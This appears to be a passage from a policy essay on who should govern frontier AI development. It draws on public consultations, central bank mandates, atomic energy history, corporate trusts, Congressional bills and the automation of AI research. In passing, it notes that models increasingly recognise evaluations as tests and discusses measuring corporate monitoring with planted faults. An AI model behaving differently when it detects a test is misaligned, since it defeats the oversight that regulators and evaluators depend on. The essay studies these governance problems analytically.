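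Calls to extend the 14-day limit began almost immediately. Britain's embryo research regulator has recommended a limit of 28 days, and on 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30. Researchers could then study how the brain, spinal cord and other organs begin to form, which might help prevent miscarriages. They would have to justify a specific limit for each project going beyond 14 days, and the regulator would enforce it.

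The council first consulted the public. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes discussions with 129 people from 21 groups, including some whom researchers seldom hear from, and a summit of around 100 people who broadly resembled the UK population. Most people at the summit wanted to keep a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where it should be. The organisers did not ask them to vote on the options, so the figure of 30 days came from the council's experts.

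Smajdor objects that participants learned about the benefits mostly from scientists, who would gain from a longer limit and whose earlier promises about embryo research now seem exaggerated. Cavaliere worries that the public would lose trust if the limit moved because scientists can now pass it. An AI company raises the same suspicion if it loosens a threshold just as its models reach it. But scientists can't change the embryo limit themselves; Parliament would have to do it, and it can still refuse.

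### Who writes down a model's values

AI companies now publish documents that state how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. The January 2026 version lists five Anthropic staff as authors, with contributions from many others and from several Claude models. It covers questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as when to put a user's freedom ahead of preventing harm. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, notes that the document also ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that build on Claude, and the businesses' instructions above those of users.

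Anthropic consulted outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy on Claude's constitution, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The company also asked for criticism after publishing it. Navon (2026) responded in *Claude’s Constitution* with a critique based on Jewish ethics, and Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, urged the company to tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Anthropic thanks its outside reviewers in the document but does not identify what they changed. Without a record of each suggestion and the company's answer, readers cannot tell whether the consultation made any difference.

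OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and anyone at the company can propose a change. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, but a group of employees from several departments approves the final text, and no one outside the company has a vote. The procedure is still more open than that of most companies.

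### Experiments in public input

The best-known early experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, sex, income and region, proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the most widely supported proposals into a 75-clause constitution. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and compared them.

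*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the public's model performed as well as the company's or better. The result counters a common worry that public input would make models worse. The exercise had little effect on products. Anthropic later added a principle from it, about respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but did not adopt the public's whole document.

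Researchers still use that document. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests a way of training models on human ratings so that the raters' influence matches the make-up of the US adult population. It uses the document's 75 clauses to judge the resulting models. The training method could correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, although rating answers gives people much less influence than choosing the rules.

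#### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

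To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, the researchers had a model look for patterns and draft new rules, and separately had a researcher read the responses and write proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

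Participants therefore changed the text of a document that shapes a widely used product, which is more than most consultations achieve. But OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the possible answers, decided which changes to accept, and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company acknowledged most of these limits, and also that a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. The 80% figure mainly shows that people agreed with OpenAI about the answers they saw, and they did not say whether OpenAI should be the one to decide.

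Anthropic has heard from many more people. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so the survey left out people who avoid AI but are still exposed to its risks. Anthropic also asked about participants' hopes and fears, not about any decision it was about to make.

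Companies that use AI to make consultation cheaper may miss minority views. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries of public comments systematically underrepresent these views, which are often the ones a consultation most needs to find. Replacing the participants with simulated citizens would be worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared such simulations with a real exercise and found that a simulated discussion can look like deliberation even when the simulated views don't match the population's or change as they would in a real discussion. Even a perfect simulation could only predict what people would say, without giving them any influence over the decision.

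### What polls say about who should decide

Polls suggest that most Americans do not want AI companies to decide alone. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80% of American adults preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems. However, the Pew Research Center reported the same year that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, similar to the 59% who had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

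In Britain, a 2025 survey cited by the Science Media Centre found that only 12% of respondents felt the public was involved in decisions about science and technology. All these surveys predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed opinions. The surveys are good evidence that people are dissatisfied with who decides now, but weak evidence for any particular alternative, because respondents can't compare the options in the few minutes a questionnaire takes.

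### How to tell influence from display

A company can gain a good deal from appearing to consult people, so someone judging a consultation should ask whether the question was still open, whether the people consulted could say no, and whether anyone had to act on their answer. The table applies these tests to the cases above.

| Process | Was the question open? | Could participants say no? | Whom did the answer bind? |
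|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board, 1976–1977 | Yes, on safety | Yes, by recommending a ban | Harvard and MIT, once the council made it law |
| Warnock committee, 1982–1984 | Yes | Yes, and three members did | UK researchers, once Parliament made it law |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Yes, since participants proposed the rules | They could reject rules, but not the model | An experimental model |
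| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Yes, on how platforms should respond | Yes, to particular measures | Platforms, once the government legislated |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Only on answers OpenAI had selected | No | Nobody, though OpenAI adopted some changes |
| UK embryo dialogue, 2026 | Yes, including keeping the limit | They could object, but did not vote | Nobody, though it informed the experts' report |
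| Feedback on Claude's constitution, 2026 | Partly, since Anthropic can revise the text | No | Nobody |

The Cambridge board and the Warnock committee each advised an elected body that could turn the advice into law, though neither had binding power itself. No elected body has this role in the companies' experiments, so a company can ignore any answer it dislikes.

A company can try to bind itself, but it can usually undo the commitment later. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on its decisions about users' posts, and eventually funded it with more than $200 million. Stanger points out that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned the company's fact-checking and rewrote its speech rules without consulting or warning the board. The board had real power over individual posts, but none over this more important decision.

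Whoever chooses the question also has a lot of influence. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that debates about testing frontier models leave out who decides when and where companies develop them. For example, a panel that may discuss only how polite a model should be has no influence over whether to train it.

A stronger process for AI could start with a specific question, such as whether a model should report users it suspects of serious crimes. Anthropic has so far decided this alone. A legislature or regulator, not a company, would convene a panel of members of the public to answer it. The usual method, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), is to invite between 10,000 and 30,000 people at random and then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population. Perhaps 100 people would spend several weekends questioning company researchers, lawyers and critics,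 and they could answer that models should never report users. The regulator would have to adopt the panel's answer within three months or publish its reasons for refusing, and companies would have to follow the regulator's decision.

Such a panel could not and should not meet every time an engineer changes a scoring program. When Parliament set the 14-day limit, it created an expert authority to license individual experiments and kept the power to change the limit.

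## Giving experts a legal mandate

Legislatures have given experts much larger decisions than embryo licences. Twelve unelected people set short-term interest rates for the whole US economy. Congress gave them this power through a mandate, which is a task and its limits set by law, and Congress can change it.

### How central banks answer for interest rates

Twelve people vote on the Federal Open Market Committee, part of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Seven are governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for terms of up to 14 years. Their terms are staggered, so a president can seldom replace most of them at once, and the law forbids dismissing one without cause. The other five run regional reserve banks. Congress requires the committee to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The committee announces who voted for and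 against each decision, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. Its chair testifies to Congress twice a year.

Britain separates the goal from the method more sharply. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee choose the interest rate they think will meet it. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. In an extreme emergency the Treasury can give the Bank orders on interest rates, which Parliament has to approve within 28 days, but no government has used this power.

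Governments could set interest rates themselves, and many did until the 1990s. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 why this can go wrong even when a government means well, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later put the problem into a simple model. Let π be inflation above the target, and πᵉ the amount people expected when they agreed wages and prices. Inflation does harm, but a surprise burst of it briefly creates jobs. Suppose the government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

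L = ½π² − k(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and k is the value the government places on the jobs that each point of surprise inflation creates. Once people have fixed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = k. If k is 4, it chooses 4 points of extra inflation. But people can work this out beforehand, so they expect 4 points, nobody is surprised and no jobs are created. The loss is ½ × 4², or 8. If the government instead hands the decision to someone who cares only about inflation, for whom k is zero, inflation stays on target and the loss is zero, even by the government's own standards.

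The evidence mostly supports this. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that a country where powerful groups dislike inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent central bank, so independence could partly reflect that dislike rather than cause the low inflation. Independence also doesn't guarantee low inflation. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor had to write repeated letters of explanation, but nobody on the committee lost a job over it. Central bankers are accountable mainly because they must explain themselves to a legislature that could rewrite their mandate.

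### Tucker's conditions, applied to AI training

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that economic arguments alone are "not remotely sufficient" to justify this much unelected power. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that people cannot vote out unelected officials, and that judges cannot make up for this by checking that the officials obey the law. His book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets conditions that a task should meet before a legislature gives it to an agency insulated from everyday politics.

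The legislature should be able to state a goal clearly enough for people to tell whether the agency has met it. Tucker finds even the Federal Reserve's goals too vague, and says in Brookings' *A veteran central banker’s advice to Congress and the Fed* that Congress should be much more specific about them. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2% inflation target in 2012. Goals for AI training are vaguer still. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and nobody could say at the end of a given year whether the company had done so.

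Society's preferences about the goal should also be fairly settled. Nearly everyone prefers 2% inflation to 10%. People probably agree just as widely that AI should not help terrorists start a pandemic, but they disagree about how much progress to give up to reduce risk. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties negotiating a safety bill could not agree on how far it should go.

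AI training fits Tucker's requirement well that elected politicians would struggle to keep a promise on their own. A politician who has promised strict safety rules may relax them when a rival country pulls ahead or an important employer complains. Companies have the same difficulty, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its promise to pause. In the model above, k would be what the decision-maker gains by going ahead, and it should be much smaller for an outside body than for the company.

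Tucker also wants good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, and central bankers know roughly how higher interest rates slow spending. An AI regulator would have to rely heavily on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. Because catastrophes are rare, years without one would be weak evidence of the regulator's skill. It could measure smaller things, such as how many planted faults a company's monitoring catches. Those figures would be useful, but they would not show how much the regulator had reduced the chance of a disaster.

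AI training falls furthest short of the condition that an independent agency should not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Setting interest rates strains this condition too, since a rise hurts borrowers and helps savers. But whoever trains a model must decide whether it may report its users to the police, how it handles political disputes, and who may use its most dangerous abilities.

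Legislators must also be able to supervise the agency. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions. Without a similar office, a committee questioning an AI regulator would depend heavily on witnesses from the AI companies.

AI can still be regulated even if it fails these tests. Tucker distinguishes degrees of insulation, and a regulator that has to make value judgements can operate under closer political control. A narrower task might justify more independence. Congress could, for example, require a developer to stop training any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a weapon capable of killing thousands, until the model's safeguards pass an outside test. Five experts with staggered six-year terms could rule on individual models and publish their votes and reasons, but they would have no authority over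 a model's political slant or tone.

A determined president might be able to end their independence, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. The experience of nuclear scientists in the 1950s showed how much such protection can matter.

### Atomic energy after the war

In October 1945 the War Department asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill. The bill would have created a part-time commission with wide powers over nuclear research, allowed military officers to serve on it, and set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence supported it, and a House committee at first held only one day of hearings.

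Many younger scientists were furious. Wartime secrecy had kept them from appealing to the public with the Franck Report, but now the bomb was public knowledge. They formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, joined them into a national federation and went to Washington, where they explained nuclear physics to members of Congress and reporters. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Act put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee them.

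The scientists had changed what Congress did, but they did not get everything they wanted. While senators were considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the senators strengthened both the bill's secrecy rules and the military's role. Under the final act, most information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) see the act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

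#### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The act also set up a nine-member General Advisory Committee, appointed by the president, to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer was its first chairman. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful.

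Eight members of the advisory committee met at the end of October. They thought a determined effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, but they unanimously advised against it. Six said the United States should never build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop such weapons, and expected that existing methods could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

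The commissioners split three to two against the crash programme. Truman then turned to his secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The three met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and decided to go ahead.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later argued that waiting would have put the country at little risk, because it already had very powerful fission bombs and could have caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and kept developing the bomb. Both could be right, because waiting might have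 done the United States little harm even if the Soviet Union had carried on.

The committee got much further than Szilard's petition had. It gave its advice before the decision, reached the president's advisers, and made an honest forecast even though the forecast helped its opponents' case. But its members had no power to delay the programme and could not take a secret dispute to the public. Their moral objections were also easier to set aside than their technical judgement, because Truman could reasonably ask why nine people appointed for their scientific knowledge should decide what was evil. An advisory committee can make a leader consider an argument, but the leader can still reject it, as Truman did in seven minutes.

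#### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Four years later, Oppenheimer's advice became part of a case against him. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been chief aide to the joint committee of Congress, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Lewis Strauss, who had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, now chaired the commission. Most of the commission's charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives from before and during the war, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

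A board of three heard the case in the spring of 1954. The commission's lawyer could use files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see, and the FBI listened in on his conversations with them. The case against him had some basis, because he admitted lying to security officers during the war. The board found that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his contract as a consultant was due to end. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been flawed.

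An adviser who needs a security clearance can lose it, and the job, for giving unwelcome advice. Other scientists could see this, and some presumably became more careful about what they said. Anyone who advises the government on secret AI work faces the same risk unless the law lets them appeal to someone outside the agency.

Civilian control did not make the commission trustworthy, either. It tested weapons and promoted nuclear power while it was responsible for the safety of both, and its officials told people living downwind of the Nevada test site that the fallout posed no danger. In 1974 Congress passed a law moving reactor safety to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1990 it apologised to the people downwind.

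A government that licenses AI models will also want to use them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials who could also withhold permission to train a model could make a much stronger threat, and make it more quietly. Any licensing body should therefore be separate from the agencies that buy AI, and companies should be able to challenge its orders in court.

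### Company boards and trusts

Companies have tried to create their own check by giving people with no financial interest power over the board, but the results so far are not encouraging.

#### OpenAI's board

In 2023 a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI's business. The directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was also in doubt. Altman was back in four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

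OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it depended on staff who could leave and investors who could fund them elsewhere. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued their work there, and the board would have controlled a company that could no longer do it. A regulator would have been in a stronger position, because its orders would have applied to Microsoft too. The directors also weakened their case by failing to explain it, which left employees with nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Central bankers, by contrast, have to give reasons when they vote against their colleagues.

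In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to add safeguards or halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of the terms, which gives public officials a role they lacked in 2023. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

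#### Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust remained in place after the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026. The trust has five seats. It elects a majority of the company's seven directors and can remove those it elects. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Before the listing, the company had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

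Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under unpublished terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Most likely, the trust cannot forbid a training run directly but can replace the directors who allow one, which is a strong threat but slow to carry out.

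It also works only if the trust fills its seats. The trust can appoint a majority of the board, but in early October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, as loops pointed out, so its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

The founders' majority of the general votes comes from one special share, which also lets them elect the directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share lapses after the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Until then, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares began trading 34% above their offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34%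 above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Protection from shareholders could help Anthropic accept a costly delay, but it doesn't oblige the founders to accept one. Anthropic also lacks some of the usual safeguards. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes how the company used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

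Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Its newest members are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The others run a global health organisation and a national security think tank. All are distinguished, but none is known for training frontier models, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. At the Federal Reserve, Bernanke had a goal set by Congress and his votes were public, whereas the trust publishes neither its votes nor the agreement that governs it.

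The trust is also not well separated from the company. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a Federal Reserve governor who leaves before the end of a term cannot work for a member bank for two years, a rule meant to prevent suspicion that the prospect of a bank job influenced the governor's decisions.

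| Body | Who appoints its members? | What can it block? | Has it ever done so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Open Market Committee | The president and Senate appoint seven; the regional banks' directors choose five, with the governors' approval | It makes the decision itself | It sets rates about eight times a year |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | The president | Nothing | It advised against the crash programme, and Truman went ahead |
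| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | The sitting directors | Almost anything, by replacing the chief executive | It dismissed Altman, who returned after four days |
| OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | The foundation's sitting directors | It can replace the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release | No publicly known case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | It can replace most of the directors | No publicly known case |

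A body that has never used its power may still influence people who know it could. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the public has almost no way to require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue a listed public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

### What Congress has considered

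After the incidents of summer 2026, senators from both parties tried to put a public body in charge. A draft under negotiation in September would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

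Some senators tried a faster route by asking the Senate to pass their bills unanimously, without a formal vote. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried this in mid-September with his AI Emergency Button Act, which The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes as a "kill switch" bill, but another senator blocked it. On 29 September a Republican blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary Joint Commitment the same day. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would try again. A single objection defeats such a request, so neither failure shows how a majority would have voted.

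#### Mandatory review

A mandatory review would fix the main weakness of today's evaluators, who depend on an invitation from the company. It would also bind every developer in the country. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a review in 2025. Under their proposal, the Energy Department would test advanced models, and developers that released one without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. A year later, the senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

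One practical objection is that the government has few people who can review these models. They could rush and give the public false confidence, or delay useful models for months. A review before release would also miss much of the danger from internal use. Congress could instead require the review before a company first uses a model internally, but that would make the shortage of reviewers worse.

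Overriding state laws is probably the most contentious part of any federal bill. It would give companies one set of rules instead of dozens, but a weak federal law could leave the public with less protection than it has now. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

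#### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as AI with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

One clear advantage of a ban under Tucker's conditions is that elected politicians would make the choice about values themselves. A ban would also remove the pressure on each American company to keep up with the others. But somebody would still have to decide which systems count, and an article in *Reason* in November argued that the precursor traits would make some of today's AI illegal. China might keep developing the banned systems, and people would lose the benefits of better models or wait longer for them. Also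 in November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This would cover less ordinary work, but the boundary would be hard to draw now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies.

#### Licensing

A licensing system would allow development to continue but require permission for the riskiest steps. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Mark and Scher suggest requiring approval before a developer trains a frontier model, publishes its weights or sells access to it. They point to the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft's design and then its manufacture; the Food and Drug Administration, which follows a drug from the laboratory to the market; and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires permission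 both to build a reactor and to run it.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs for the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's safety data inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, but comparatively few in the United States. Kelsey could refuse approval without proving that the drug was dangerous, while the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch effectively had to prove that their seals would fail.

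Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, since a small rival may be unable to afford the paperwork. It can be very slow, too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap. Charging companies fees may partly solve the problem of delay. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines, and approvals have become much faster. A regulator that depends on fees may come to treat the companies as customers, so Congress should set the fees in advance and make them payable whatever the regulator decides.

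American law is also an obstacle. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would need a new act of Congress, because courts now expect clear authorisation for rules of great economic importance. They think free-speech law probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, so licensing would be easier to defend than classifying research. A court would probably allow secrecy orders on research only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They expect slow federal rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to licensing, since a rule could be out of date before it took effect.

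Congress could write the goal, the limits and the rights of appeal into the act and let the agency change its technical tests within days, as long as it published each change and invited objections afterwards. The licensing powers could also expire every three years unless Congress renewed them, which would force legislators to check how the agency had used them. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Transformer judged in a November 2026 analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature.

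## Acting before AI does the research

Even if Congress passes a strong law in 2027, regulators will need time to hire staff and develop tests, while AI takes over more of the research the law covers. Most of the checks described so far work because a company needs many skilled people, who can bargain, refuse, resign together or tell a regulator what they have seen. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems, gradually removes that need.

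### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

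In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise could come from people learning what agents do well.

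Agents are weaker at deciding what to work on. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

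Anthropic rates AI involvement in its work on a scale from none to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic listed tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each one, and other copies of Claude then assigned the grades. A company that wants to show how automated it has become, or how cautious it has been, should not rely on its own model to measure this.

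METR's researchers examined the same question from outside, with unusually good access. They found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Google saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research.

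These measures count different things, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. But the OpenAI and Anthropic figures show that AI is quickly taking over the work of carrying out research, while people still choose most of the questions.

### What happens to the power to refuse

Some top researchers worry that their bargaining power could shrink as AI does more of the work of improving models, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026). They expect their expertise to command such high pay for only a limited time. Axios did not say how many researchers share this worry, but a simple example shows why it is reasonable.

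Suppose a new model takes 200 people 12 months to build, and 30 of them refuse to work on it. Assume that everyone does an equal and interchangeable share of the work and that the company cannot hire replacements. Assume too that the AI never refuses, has all the chips it needs and needs no staff time for supervision.

| Share of the work AI does | People needed to finish in 12 months | Delay to a 12-month deadline if 30 refuse | Delay if the company keeps everyone on the project to finish sooner | Refusals needed to delay the 12-month deadline by at least 64 days |
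|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 64 days | 64 days | 30 |
| Half | 100 | None | 32 days | 115 |
| 95% | 10 | None | 3 days | 192 |

Without AI, 170 people have to do the work of 200, which takes 12 × 200/170, or about 14.1 months. If AI does half the work, the company needs only 100 people to meet its deadline, and 170 are willing. If it would rather keep everyone on the project and finish in six months, the refusal delays it by about a month. If AI does 95% of the work, the project takes 18 days with everyone working, and the refusal adds about three days.

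The assumption that people are interchangeable is the least realistic. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. If only ten people can do those tasks, each has far more leverage than one person among 200. Automation could therefore strengthen a few specialists even as it weakens everyone else. But a chief executive can choose ten people for their loyalty much more easily than 200, and the specialists' leverage lasts only until AI can do their tasks too.

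Companies may also use AI to attempt more projects and keep hiring, as Anthropic has done. But staff have less power once a company can work without them, even if it would like to keep them. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the most advanced agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers already see agents as a substitute for a substantial part of their team.

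### A large AI workforce under a few people

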